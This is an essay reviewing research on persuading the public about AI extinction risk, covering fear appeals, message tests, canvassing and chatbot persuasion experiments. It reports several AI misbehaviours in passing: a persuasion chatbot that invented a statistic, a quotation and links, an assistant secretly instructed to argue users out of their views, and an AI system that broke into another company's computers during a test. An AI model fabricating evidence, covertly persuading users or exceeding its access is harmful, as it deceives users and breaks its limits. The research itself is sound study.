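Psychologists have studied fear appeals, messages that try to change behaviour by frightening people, since the 1950s, mostly in health campaigns. In a 1965 experiment, Howard Leventhal and two colleagues gave Yale students booklets about tetanus, some more frightening than others. The more frightening booklets made students more likely to say they wanted a vaccination. But only about 3% of students got one if their booklet lacked a map of the clinic and suggestions for fitting in a visit, compared with about 28% if it included them. The map did little for students who had not read about the danger.

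Later theories explain this by separating the threat from efficacy, the belief that some action would work and that one can take it. In 1975 Ronald Rogers proposed that the two multiply. On a scale from 0 to 10, someone who rates the threat at 9 and efficacy at 1 would have a motivation of 9, while someone who rates both at 5 would have a motivation of 25 and be more likely to act, despite being less afraid. Rogers later gave up strict multiplication because experiments did not support it. Kim Witte added in 1992 that frightened people who see nothing useful to do will try to reduce the fear instead of the danger, for instance by avoiding the subject or deciding that the warning is exaggerated.

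This is worrying for AI, because people can get vaccinated against tetanus, but a reader who learns that a company in San Francisco may end the world has no similar way to protect themselves. The theory may not hold for AI, though. Johanna, then a master's student at the University of Oxford, tested several kinds of appeal on 1,200 Americans for her dissertation. Three randomly chosen groups each read an article explaining that future AI could cause a catastrophe, either because people misused it or because it got out of control. One article described only the dangers, another emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the third began with fear and ended with hope. A fourth group read no article.

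The frightening article raised people's estimates of the risk most. Among its readers, 9% rated existential risk "extremely high" on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 2% of the control group, and the share who rated it "extremely low" fell by two thirds. Readers also found this article less credible than the others, which partly offset the effect of the fear.

All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Support was highest after the hopeful article, but the differences between the three could be due to chance. An automatic summary posted below Johanna's account still says that hope creates greater support. Support for a six-month pause in AI development was highest after the frightening article. Readers of the frightening article and readers of the hopeful one were slightly more likely than the control group to say they would read more about the risks or talk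 to someone about them.

Johanna concludes that persuading people that regulation would work seems to increase support for it even more than frightening them does. Theories of fear appeals predict this, but the experiment supports it only indirectly. Johanna randomly assigned which article people read, but not whether they believed regulation would work. People who already trust government may both expect regulation to work and support it, whatever they read. The hopeful article also differed from the frightening one in both tone and content, and either could explain its effect. Separating the two would take four articles, each giving a frightening or calm account of the danger, with or without a realistic remedy.

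According to Witte's idea, the frightening article should have led some readers to dismiss the danger and reject regulation, because it offered no remedy. Instead, readers' support for regulation rose. The survey may have supplied the remedy by asking about a regulator like the one that approves American medicines. The result also agrees with research on other subjects. In 2015, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined 127 papers on fear appeals and found that the messages worked better with advice on what to do, but still worked somewhat without it and did not generally backfire.

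Johanna acknowledges faults in the dissertation, including too many tests without firm predictions and trouble choosing the right statistics. The director of the Existential Risk Observatory also pointed out that it used only one article for each emotion, so a better-written hopeful article might have done best.

Credibility may be a bigger obstacle when the warning comes from an AI company. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) observes that when such a company says its future products could be vastly more powerful, the obvious reply is "Then why are you racing to build it?" The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) draws on interviews, group discussions and survey experiments with 8,255 Americans. It advises campaigners to move away from stories of inevitable harm and explain how people could design AI to serve the public. The research focused on matters such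 as bias, but the advice should apply at least as strongly to extinction, where people find it harder to see what anyone could do.

### The case for talking about jobs and children

Some people who believe in the risk of extinction think it is the wrong thing to tell the public about. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that campaigners should begin with jobs, children and relationships. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to engage the public with AI's risks, and a co-author works for the campaign agency Blue State. This work gives them practical experience and a professional interest in the strategy they recommend. They admit that early warnings of mortal danger moved them and their colleagues to act, but they think people like themselves are unusual.

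Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons. The first is that reminders of death make people defensive. According to terror management theory, people who think about dying cling to their existing view of the world and push the reminder away, so a title like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would catch their attention and then lose it. The evidence for the theory is weaker than Trippenbach and colleagues suggest. In 2022 a team of 21 laboratories reported that it could not reproduce one of the theory's classic results, although some defenders of the theory dispute the analysis. The theory also seems to imply that messages about children's suicides, which Trippenbach and colleagues recommend, would make people defensive.

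They also say that people underestimate exponential growth. If a system's abilities doubled every six months, they would be four times as great after one year and 1,024 times as great after five. Someone who extended the first year's growth in a straight line would expect them to be only 16 times as great after five years. This mistake could well explain why forecasts of sudden superintelligence feel unrealistic. But it would also make people underestimate future job losses, so it is no reason to talk about jobs instead.

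Trippenbach and colleagues' third reason is that nobody has personal experience of an AI takeover. They rely on the self-reference effect, the finding that people remember information better when they relate it to themselves. It makes sense that people would also care more about such information, but the finding is only about memory. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that these mechanisms apply to AI.

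In an October 2025 survey, 1,063 Americans compared 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, they saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall and last or second to last in most demographic groups, though they ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

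This method ranks messages well because people cannot call all of them persuasive, but for the same reason it cannot show whether any of them works. One theme would have come last whether all 18 would have moved people to act or none would have. The survey also recorded only what people said would move them, not what they did. In the researchers' focus groups, people worried about their jobs but rarely connected the worry to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

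Three messages per theme is also a small sample. Mental health did badly largely because of one message, about an AI therapist that made someone "doubt what's even real anymore". Without it, the theme would have scored about zero, meaning that people chose its messages as best and worst equally often. A better message about extinction might likewise have raised that theme's score. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about extinction, which suggests that people respond to enormous dangers when they can picture them.

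To advise on whom to approach, Trippenbach and colleagues used a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. For each of 15 pairs of opposing statements, participants marked where their own view fell between the two. The researchers combined overlapping answers into a few broad dimensions, then used a statistical model to sort participants into 20 groups whose members held similar views. They recommend approaching two of these groups in particular.

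"Tech-Positive Urbanites", an estimated 20.2 million people, use AI heavily and often protest or take part in politics. They are twice as likely as others to say that AI could soon do almost everything in their job. "World Guardians", an estimated 31.2 million, are older, better off and socially progressive. They worry more about future generations than about their own jobs, and 60% think AI is regulated too little.

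The researchers picked these groups because they were already concerned and politically active, so naturally they look easy to mobilise. The message test covered only Americans and did not report results for these groups. World Guardians might even prefer to hear about extinction, since they already see AI as adding to other threats to humanity, such as war.

### Plain warnings and the events of 2026

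Nate Soares thinks people should state the danger plainly, and he can cite the response to his talk at Harvard as evidence. After the talk, 96% of those who answered both of Kestin and Soares' surveys agreed that existential risk from AI should be a global priority. But the audience had chosen to spend an hour on the subject, while Trippenbach and colleagues tested single sentences on people who had not. Both results could be right, because a campaigner with an hour and a willing audience can answer objections, which isn't possible on a poster.

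Trippenbach and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that there was no strong evidence of growing public concern about existential risks. This was soon out of date on awareness, which rose by 10 points during 2026 by the Existential Risk Observatory's measure. Concern changed less, at least at first, but by September it had clearly risen among liberals.

The rise does not refute their main argument, which is about getting people to act, because most voters who thought extinction from AI was likely still left AI out of their top two issues. It also does not show that plain warnings work, since people were hearing about lost jobs and about chatbots and children too. Interest in one of these subjects may lead to interest in another. In August 2025, after news that a 16-year-old had killed himself following conversations with a chatbot, searches for "AI suicide" jumped and searches for "AI extinction"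 rose with them. Trippenbach and colleagues take this as a sign that there is little interest in extinction for its own sake. It could equally mean that some people who read about the boy's death went on to ask what else AI might do.

The events of 2026 also make the distinction between catastrophic and concrete messages less clear. A 27-year-old gave up a well-paid job because he thought his employer might get everyone killed, and an AI system broke into another company's computers during a test. Both events are easy to picture. None of this had happened when Trippenbach and colleagues tested their messages, and a campaigner writing three new sentences about extinction today would have much more material to use.

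## Conversations with friends, strangers and chatbots

In conversation, a speaker can find out what the listener doubts and respond to that. If a friend asks why people couldn't just switch the AI off, the speaker can answer that question and skip the rest. A leaflet writer has to guess which objections readers have, and even the most common objection in Rethink Priorities' survey of doubters came from only 36% of them.

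Listeners also judge the speaker, and they usually know more about a friend or relative than about the person who wrote a headline. They often know whether that person panics easily and whether their past warnings were right. A warning from a level-headed colleague may therefore count for more than one from a famous scientist on television, but one from a relative who has repeatedly predicted financial crashes may make the whole idea look silly.

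### Opinion leaders and doorsteps

In *Personal Influence* (1955), the sociologists Elihu Katz and Paul Lazarsfeld argued that ideas from the mass media often reach people in two steps. Opinion leaders, who follow a subject more closely than their friends, pick up ideas from newspapers and broadcasts and pass them on in conversation with their own interpretation. For AI, the opinion leader might be a colleague who tries every new chatbot. The book draws on interviews with about 800 women in Decatur, Illinois, about who had influenced their recent choices in shopping, fashion, films and public affairs. Katz and Lazarsfeld found opinion leaders at every level of society, and a woman whose friends took her advice on films did not necessarily advise them on politics.

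People can be wrong about what influenced them, and later researchers found that most people hear major news directly from the media. The two-step flow may therefore better describe what happens after people first hear of AI risk than how they first hear of it. Someone might see Jacob Coxon's warning on the evening news, then decide what they think of it over lunch with a colleague the next day.

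Experiments with canvassers test the effects of conversation more directly. Broockman and Kalla (2016), in *Durably reducing transphobia*, tested ten-minute doorstep conversations about transgender people in the Miami area. They randomly assigned 1,825 registered voters to a visit about this subject or about recycling, and 501 people came to the door. Canvassers asked people for their views, showed them a video with arguments on both sides, and invited them to talk about a time when others had judged them for being different. This technique is called deep canvassing and involves a lot of listening.

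On a scale of warmth towards transgender people, the conversations produced a gain of about 10 points. By comparison, Americans' warmth towards gay men and lesbians rose by 8.5 points between 1998 and 2012. The conversations still had an effect three months later. Participants answered what looked like an unrelated university survey with dozens of other questions, so they had little reason to give answers that would please the canvassers. (The two researchers had also helped to expose an earlier canvassing study, which *Science* retracted in 2015 after one of its authors could not produce the data.)

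Later experiments found smaller effects. Kalla and Broockman (2019), in *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation*, report three of them, in which 230 canvassers spoke to 6,869 voters. In the first, some canvassers only gave arguments in favour of unauthorised immigrants, while others also exchanged personal stories with voters and listened without judging them. Arguments alone had no detectable effect. Adding the stories and listening improved attitudes by 0.08 standard deviations for at least four months, enough to move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. Phone conversations about transgender people had half that effect.

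Kalla and Broockman argue that people resist persuasion to protect their self-image. Changing their minds means admitting a mistake, and it can feel like being manipulated. Stories and respectful listening make it less embarrassing. If this is right, arguments might persuade more people about AI risk than about immigration, because few people have built their identity on the belief that AI is harmless. But stories may be harder to use, because nobody can remember losing control to a machine more capable than themselves in the way that most people can remember being judged unfairly.

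### An experiment nobody seems to have run

No randomised experiment appears to have tested whether a conversation with another person changes views on AI risk. The closest study is Kestin and Soares' survey of the Harvard audience, which measured the effect of a public event.

Cost is one likely reason. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.08 standard deviations, researchers would need about 2,450 people who had the conversation and 2,450 who talked about something else. Broockman and Kalla invited 68,378 voters to get 501 people to the door. At that rate, detecting an effect this small on views about AI risk would take about 670,000 invitations, though adjusting for people's earlier answers could cut this by more than half.

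A cheaper experiment could use existing friendships. Volunteers who worry about AI would each name two unconvinced friends, and a coin toss would decide which one they talked to about AI risk that month. Researchers would then survey both friends on a range of subjects. The volunteers would know their friends' doubts, as people do in ordinary life, and changes in the other friend's answers would show how much opinion had shifted without the conversation. The experiment would need hundreds of volunteers, or thousands if the effect was small, and some would raise the subject with the second friend anyway.

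### Accounts of real conversations

Without experiments, the best evidence is people's accounts of their own conversations. These accounts can show how a conversation goes wrong, but not how often that happens, because people write about the conversations they found interesting.

In the autumn of 2024 the AI safety researchers Jeffrey Ladish and Eli Tyre invited sceptics to talk to them for 30 to 60 minutes. They particularly wanted people who had used ChatGPT and heard some of the arguments but didn't see how AI could take control from humanity. One sceptic described the conversation in a blog post, *AI Safety*. The sceptic liked the format because Ladish and Tyre made specific arguments and seemed to want to learn which premises sounded implausible to someone new to the arguments. The three mostly agreed about what AI can do today but disagreed about the future, which the sceptic thinks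 people are very bad at predicting.

The sceptic remained unconvinced, but a survey question about probability would have missed much of the conversation's effect. It led to a long reading list with works on both sides, and to notes on an introduction to AI safety that the sceptic found even-handed. The post still mistakenly says that the arguments seem to rely on a kind of consciousness unlike ours, although researchers' main argument requires only a capable system with the wrong goal. Either the subject never came up or the sceptic didn't retain the correction.

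The sceptic in the same post has hardly thought about the philosophical questions, such as whether anyone can build a mind from silicon, and so gives weight to what experts agree on. Many newcomers are probably in this position, because in an hour they can hear the arguments but not check them.

One writer who often speaks in public about AI risk finds it hard to discuss with friends. When a friend asks about work, the writer gives an honest and rather dark answer, and the friend becomes kind. This annoys the writer, because the friend is responding to a worried person and not to a danger they both face. Changing the subject feels like a waste, but discussing solutions invites hard questions about China, Donald Trump and market forces from someone who doesn't think there is a problem to solve. Once, when the writer pointed out that they were talking past each other, the conversation turned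 sour.

One reader compared hearing a friend talk about AI risk to having a religious friend who keeps trying to convert you. You sympathise but don't take the belief seriously, and you lose patience if it goes on. The writer had thought of a similar case and admitted that it would be hard not to be condescending. A friend's kindness may therefore be a poor sign of agreement, and could mislead anyone who judges a conversation by how pleasant it was.

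In conversation, a speaker can answer a listener's doubts, but the listener can also steer the discussion towards questions that matter little. Another reader discussed the risk with an open-minded philosophy professor and got stuck on whether moral truths exist independently of what anyone thinks, a subject an article would have left out. The reader later realised that the question hardly mattered, since an AI system could be wrong about morality or disregard it.

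Some people who know the arguments well have stopped raising them. One AI safety researcher, tired after five years of these debates, now describes the job to strangers in abstract terms. The researcher tells a passenger on a flight to California about ways to stop an untrusted AI from misbehaving, without mentioning that it could kill everyone. The researcher argues that a bold claim invites people to put effort into a reply, so it is rude to announce that we are all going to die and then refuse to discuss it. In the researcher's view, anyone who isn't prepared to defend the claim should leave it to someone who is.

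This is considerate to the passenger but, as the researcher concedes, it hides what the speaker thinks. If many experts did the same, the public would hear about AI risk mainly from enthusiasts who had not yet tired of the subject. Some of these enthusiasts explain it well. The researcher had watched a young, well-informed campaigner explain the risk to a man who had apparently never heard the arguments. This is one of the few first-hand reports of something close to a first encounter, but it doesn't record what the man thought of the arguments.

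The most encouraging report, *voters are surprisingly open to talking about ai risk*, comes from a volunteer with about 160 hours of canvassing experience. In the spring of 2026, the volunteer approached voters in New York for Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who favours AI safety laws. The volunteer told them that people could lose control of AI and that the companies building it don't fully understand how it works. About 90% of the voters had the full conversation, a rate the volunteer had never seen with any other issue.

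A reader doubted that voters had understood "lose control" as intended. Companies, governments and employers already use AI in ways that ordinary people can't control, and voters may have been agreeing about that. The volunteer replied that members of a political alliance don't need to share the same fear, and had deliberately not asked anyone to worry about extinction more than unemployment. That may be good campaigning, but the account is therefore evidence only that voters will talk about AI, not that they accept the claim about extinction. The volunteer was also the only judge of which conversations had been persuasive.

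### Should the speaker sound sure?

Soares (2025), in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, argues that listeners will treat the idea of extinction as shameful if the speaker seems ashamed to believe in it, and are more likely to take it seriously if the speaker presents it as an obvious and serious threat. By courage Soares mainly means naming the danger one really believes in, politely if need be. Someone who fears superintelligence but talks only about terrorists using AI lacks courage in this sense, as does someone who calls the risk tiny but worth attention while privately thinking it large.

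One of Soares' examples is a dinner with an elected official. Soares had urged the other guests to speak their minds, but the boldest claim they made was that future AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence might wipe out humanity, and that the process could start within three years. Soares also cites advance praise for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Of about seven national security professionals approached, five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time.

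Soares acknowledges that this evidence is selective. Famous people seldom replied to unexpected emails, and most elected officials and people working in AI declined to comment. More importantly, nobody in these stories compared a confident speaker with an embarrassed one. The official at the dinner was already worried, and the timid guests did not change that. One reader pointed out that the story shows which beliefs appeal to an official, not how to express them.

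Soares and a friend also drew opposite lessons from SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety that the governor vetoed in 2024. The friend, who had helped write it, thought a slightly weaker bill might have passed. Soares thought the bill had failed to convey the danger, because politicians saw such rules as an attempt to hold back an ordinary industry. He thought few people who expected everyone to die would respond by asking companies for annual reports. Soares acknowledges that the veto fits both explanations.

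Buck Shlegeris, who leads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, agreed in reply that speakers shouldn't seem ashamed, but thought it a mistake to treat a claim as obvious when the listener doesn't find it so. The listener may wonder whether the speaker is an ideologue or thinks the listener is stupid, and may feel unable to say "actually that's not obvious, why do you think that?" Shlegeris prefers to state concerns plainly while indicating which ones are harder to accept. Most people find it easier to believe that AI will matter enormously than that it might try to take what belongs to us.

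Soares answered that nobody should condescend or pretend to find something obvious. The aim was to keep people from getting lost in arguing whether the risk is 25% or 90% when they agree that building superintelligence with so little understanding is reckless. This brings the two much closer together, since a speaker can say, "I think this is the most likely way you'll die, and I know most people find that hard to believe."

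Research on witnesses in mock trials gives some support to both confident and cautious speech. In a 1978 experiment, people found witnesses less credible when they hedged and hesitated often. In another, published in 2007, people believed a confident witness more than a cautious one until they learned that the confident witness had made a mistake, and then they believed the cautious one more. If conversations about AI risk work the same way, sounding sure helps until the listener catches an error. That is a good reason for speakers to be confident that a serious danger exists and more careful about dates and percentages.

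### A chatbot built to argue for the risk

A chatbot can answer each person's doubts without tiring. Mikhail Samin's *We've automated x-risk-pilling people* (2025) describes one built to persuade people that AI might kill everyone. ("X-risk-pilling" is slang for converting someone to a belief in existential risk.) Samin had been talking to people from Uber drivers to parliamentary staff, using their questions to work out what they were missing, and wanted to automate this.

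The chatbot asked users how helpful its reply had been, on a scale from "Not at all" to "Completely changed my mind", which seems to have run from 0 to 10. Samin had 24 ratings, with a median of 5 and an average of 4.46. They are hard to interpret because the question asked about helpfulness, but the top of the scale described a change of mind. Someone who learned a lot and still disagreed would have no obvious rating to give. One user gave a zero because they were already convinced, though excluding that rating raises the average only to about 4.65. Samin's main worry was that people who rate a reply may differ from those who don't. There was also no comparison group, and nobody asked users for their views beforehand.

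A reader, titotal, reported that the chatbot had attributed a figure of 69% and a quotation to a real paper that contained neither, and had given links that did not work. Samin admitted that it made up links and sometimes numbers, but said this was rare because most conversations were about arguments, not surveys. Samin added that in the same conversation the chatbot had also said that surveys do not show an overwhelming majority of AI researchers expecting extinction. That is a fair defence against the charge of deliberate deception, but a user may still remember the false figure.

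Another reader, Ian Turner, asked whether the same method could persuade people that vaccines are dangerous. Samin replied that the method depends on being right, but also kept the chatbot's instructions private in case someone altered them to argue for something false. That worry is more convincing than the reply, since other researchers have used chatbots to talk people into conspiracy theories as well as out of them. A chatbot's success at changing minds about AI is therefore little evidence that it is right.

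### How persuasive chatbots are

Much stronger evidence comes from experiments on other topics. In two survey experiments with 19,145 participants, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that chatbots persuaded people more than standard campaign advertisements did. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with skilled human persuaders. British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a partner who might be a person or an AI, and rated it again. A comparison group chatted about something unrelated to politics.

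| Persuader | Preparation | Change in agreement (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of an online panel | none | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | the issues a week ahead | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | about 13 practice conversations | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 8 more hours, studying the AI that beat them | 9.7 |
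| AI | written instructions | about 13 |

The researchers estimated the persuasiveness of each human separately, and none did better than the AI's average. Participants could also give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21p, compared with 7p for talking to professional fundraisers.

The AI seems to have won by producing more material. It answered almost instantly with about 294 words, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made it write as slowly and briefly as a debater, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. The restriction also cut checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across 13 groups of conversations, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. The AI used fewer words expressing certainty than people did, so such words did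 not explain its advantage.

Timing may explain why arguments alone achieved nothing in the doorstep experiment. Kalla and Broockman were looking for lasting changes in attitudes to immigrants, while Hackenburg and colleagues took their main measurements within minutes. When Hackenburg's team contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The effect of human arguments on a doorstep may fade in much the same way.

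Chatbots can also use the doorstep technique. In *Deep Canvassing Using AI Reduces Prejudice Toward Undocumented Immigrants*, Costello, Pennycook and colleagues tested this on 1,108 Americans and reduced prejudice by 0.12 standard deviations immediately after the conversation. People may find it easier to concede to a machine. In experiments described in Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, participants were more receptive to an opposing view when they thought the message came from AI. This fits the idea that people resist persuasion to save face.

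It is uncertain whether this applies to AI risk. People might find a warning about AI from an AI especially credible, like a confession, or simply bizarre. Chatbots may also be better at making people less sure of their views than more sure. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations designed to weaken people's views on issues such as housing lowered their confidence for up to 21 days, while conversations designed to strengthen their views had no such effect. If AI risk is similar, a chatbot might raise doubts in someone who is certain that AI is harmless, but not make a worried person more worried.

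### Why covert persuasion did so little

In all these experiments, researchers arranged the conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. The researchers built an assistant with web search and a phone app, and 3,160 American voters used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The others used an ordinary assistant. At the end, some of those with the ordinary assistant had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

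The open conversation moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points in the intended direction. Eight weeks of covert argument moved it by 1 point, which could easily be chance. (On a more sensitive measure that combined three questions, the covert effect was small but probably real.)

The assistant seldom had a chance to bring up basic income. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen it do so. Velez and colleagues then added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page, but 40% still never encountered the subject. Rarity was only part of the reason, because even among people who received the covert arguments, the estimated effect was about a fifth of that of the open conversation. A passing remark in a chat about household bills is a much weaker argument than a whole conversation on the subject.

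The comparison also favours the open conversation because participants answered the questions straight after it, when the arguments were fresh and the chatbot's purpose was plain. If its effect faded as fast as those Hackenburg and colleagues measured, the 21 points would shrink to about 3 within a year. That would still exceed the effect of eight weeks of covert argument, but by a much smaller margin.

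For AI risk, the results suggest that a chatbot matters mainly when someone asks it about the subject or agrees to discuss it. Samin's chatbot depends on people choosing to visit it, and some came through advertisements. Most people who ask about AI risk will use an ordinary assistant. The 241 models in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* gave a median answer of 10%, and nine in ten answers were between 3.5% and 15.8%. Someone who asks three chatbots will therefore probably get similar numbers and may take them for independent opinions. Three AI researchers would be much more likely to disagree.

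### Persuaded or better informed?

The Hackenburg experiments suggest that people are often persuaded of claims they can't explain. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether participants thought their partner had made things up, and false claims were as likely as true ones to leave people feeling that they had learned a lot. A user who tells Samin's chatbot that it completely changed their mind may have understood the argument or met more claims than they could check.

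A better test would ask people to use what they had heard. After a conversation about AI risk, a researcher could ask why a delivery robot that scores points for parcels delivered might resist being switched off. Someone who was persuaded without understanding the argument might say that the robot wants to live, rather than that it couldn't deliver parcels once switched off. The researcher could also ask for the best objection to the argument. By this standard, the sceptic who talked to Ladish and Tyre might do better than many people who left a conversation convinced. The sceptic was mistaken about consciousness but could say exactly which steps seemed doubtful.

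Newcomers can sensibly rely on experts to judge AI risk, provided that the speaker reports the experts' views accurately. Most people who accept that smoking causes cancer couldn't explain how it does, and they are right to trust the doctors who can. For someone like the sceptic, an invented survey figure would do more damage than a bad argument, because he or she could examine the argument but would probably take the figure on trust.

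## What happens to concern afterwards

Researchers who test warnings about extinction from AI usually question people within minutes of the message, and few follow up later. The best evidence on the weeks afterwards comes from research on other subjects, where persuasion has lasted from a few days to several months.

### How quickly persuasion fades

The effects of television advertising seem to fade fastest. In early 2006 Governor Rick Perry of Texas, who was running for re-election, let political scientists choose at random where and when about $2 million of his campaign advertisements would run. Support for Perry rose strongly where the advertisements aired, but most of the gain had disappeared about a week later.

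Opinion articles have a more lasting effect. In experiments that Alexander Coppock, Emily Ekins and David Kirby published in 2018, people who read a single newspaper opinion piece moved towards its position. Roughly half of the effect remained after ten days, and little more had faded after a month.

In one of the most durable results, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in 2024 that a short conversation with a chatbot about a conspiracy theory cut believers' confidence in it by about a fifth, and that the drop was just as large two months later. Hackenburg and colleagues' chatbot, which argued about government policy, had lost most of its effect when they contacted people again after five to ten months. The longer wait may explain the difference, or people may remember an answer to their own reasons for a belief longer than they remember a stream of new facts. If the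 second explanation is right, people may remember learning why an AI system might resist being switched off, but they probably won't remember an alarming headline.

Suppose a week of warnings raises the share of Americans who are concerned from 45% to 52%, and the increase then halves every four weeks. The 7 points become 3.5 after four weeks, 1.75 after eight and less than 1 after twelve. If the increase instead fades as it did after the opinion pieces, it drops to about 3.5 points and stays there. An increase of 3.5 points represents more than 9 million American adults, but a pollster who interviewed 1,100 people after four weeks could not distinguish it from no effect, because two polls of that size can differ by about 5 points by chance.

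If a similar week of warnings came every four weeks, and each added 7 points to whatever was left of the earlier ones, the total would be 10.5 points after the second and 12.25 after the third. Eventually it would rise to 14 points just after each new warning and fall to 7 just before the next. Concern could then stay high for years even though no single warning had a lasting effect. Sixteen weeks after the last warning, less than 1 point would be left. The 10-point fall in American concern between April 2023 and late 2024 fits this pattern, but people's growing familiarity with chatbots would explain it just as well.

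Some messages become more persuasive over time. In 1951 Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave Yale students articles on questions such as whether anyone could soon build an atomic submarine. Some students thought the physicist Robert Oppenheimer had written the submarine article, while others thought it came from *Pravda*, the Soviet newspaper. At first the trusted sources persuaded far more students. Four weeks later the two groups agreed with the articles about equally, partly because students who had distrusted the source now agreed more. Later researchers have reproduced this "sleeper effect" only under certain conditions, mainly when people learn about the source after reading the message. If the effect applies to AI, someone who dismisses a warning as marketing may remember the warning after forgetting why they dismissed it.

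### First impressions and later ones

First impressions of people are powerful. In 1946 the psychologist Solomon Asch described an imaginary person to one group as intelligent, industrious, impulsive, critical, stubborn and envious, and read the same list backwards to another. The group that heard the good qualities before the bad ones thought better of the person.

Whether the first or second of two opposing arguments has the advantage depends on timing. In 1959 Norman Miller and Donald Campbell had people read the two sides of a lawsuit. Participants who read one side straight after the other and gave their opinion a week later tended to favour the side they had read first. Those who read the sides a week apart and gave their opinion immediately after the second favoured the second, presumably because they had forgotten much of the first.

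Dennis Chong and James Druckman found something similar in 2010 with political messages, including arguments for and against the Patriot Act, the American surveillance law. When days or weeks passed between competing messages, most people gave more weight to the latest one. But people who formed a definite opinion as they read tended to keep it, and gave more weight to what they had read first.

On this evidence, a film that someone saw at twelve should not outweigh an article they read at forty, at least if a pollster asks for their views that evening. A first encounter probably matters more for people who think it through. It could also matter because someone who dismisses the first version of the claim may never read a second. These experiments could not detect that effect, because the researchers showed everyone both messages. Nobody appears to have tested whether the order of arguments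 about AI risk matters. Researchers could do so by giving people the case for worrying and the case against it two weeks apart, in random order, and asking for their views a month after the second.

### How balanced information divided people

People also judge new information by the values they already hold. The legal scholar Dan Kahan and colleagues tested this in 2009 with nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules. Nanotechnology suited the test because more than 80% of the roughly 1,800 Americans in their sample had heard little or nothing about it.

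Kahan and colleagues first measured participants' values. "Hierarchical individualists" respect authority, want government to leave people and businesses alone, and tend to play down the dangers of industry. "Egalitarian communitarians" want a more equal society in which people look after one another, and tend to take those dangers seriously. The researchers then gave a randomly chosen part of the sample two short paragraphs, one on nanotechnology's possible benefits and one on its possible risks. The rest read nothing about it. All participants then judged whether the benefits or the risks would be greater.

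Among people who had read nothing, the researchers estimated that 61% of both hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians expected the benefits to outweigh the risks. Among those who had read the paragraphs, the estimate was 86% for hierarchical individualists and 23% for egalitarian communitarians. The paragraphs had no clear effect on the average, so a researcher who ignored people's values might have concluded that nobody had changed their mind.

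Information does not usually divide people as sharply as it did with nanotechnology. Coppock's *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022) brings together many survey experiments in which Democrats and Republicans read the same material. Both groups generally moved in the direction of the evidence, and by similar amounts. Opinion pieces also had about equally large effects on both parties. Nanotechnology may have been unusual because people knew so little about it, or because the text gave both sides and let readers choose which to believe. If AI followed the same pattern as nanotechnology, Americans would have been united while few of them had heard of the risk, then divided as they learned more.

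### The split between liberals and conservatives

In 2023, 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives told YouGov they were concerned about AI ending humanity. By September 2026, the share had risen to 61% among liberals and was almost unchanged among conservatives, at 44%. This 17-point gap is too large to be due to chance in a poll of ordinary size.

In the nanotechnology experiment the two groups moved in opposite directions, whereas here liberals became more worried and conservatives stayed where they were. Americans heard a great deal about extinction in the spring of 2023, and afterwards conservatives were about as worried as liberals, so something other than the warnings themselves probably drove the groups apart later.

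A study from October 2025 suggests that the split was still small then. In *What concerns people about AI?*, Travis M. reports that Clearer Thinking, which publishes tools for better reasoning, showed 403 Americans descriptions of 16 concerns about AI, from low-quality AI content and scams to superintelligence and the suffering of AI systems. Participants rated their concern about each from 0 to 4, and each person's average rating was their overall level of concern.

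The researchers tested whether twelve traits, including age, income, education and three measures of political leaning, predicted that average. Women and people who described themselves as spiritual were slightly more concerned. None of the political measures made a significant difference, and the twelve traits together explained only 8% of the variation between people. Under the heading "Concern about AI has not been politicized. Yet.", Travis M. calls this good news, because people who associate an issue with the other side often oppose solutions to it. *What's scaring people about AI?*, the shorter version of the study, limits the conclusion about politicization to the time of the survey.

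The 8% is consistent with politics mattering. Among 100 liberals and 100 conservatives who answered as YouGov's respondents did in September 2026, guessing that only the liberals were concerned would be right 117 times, compared with 105 for guessing that all 200 were. This 17-point gap explains only about 3% of the variation, because so many people on each side disagree with their own group, and that 3% could easily be part of the 8%.

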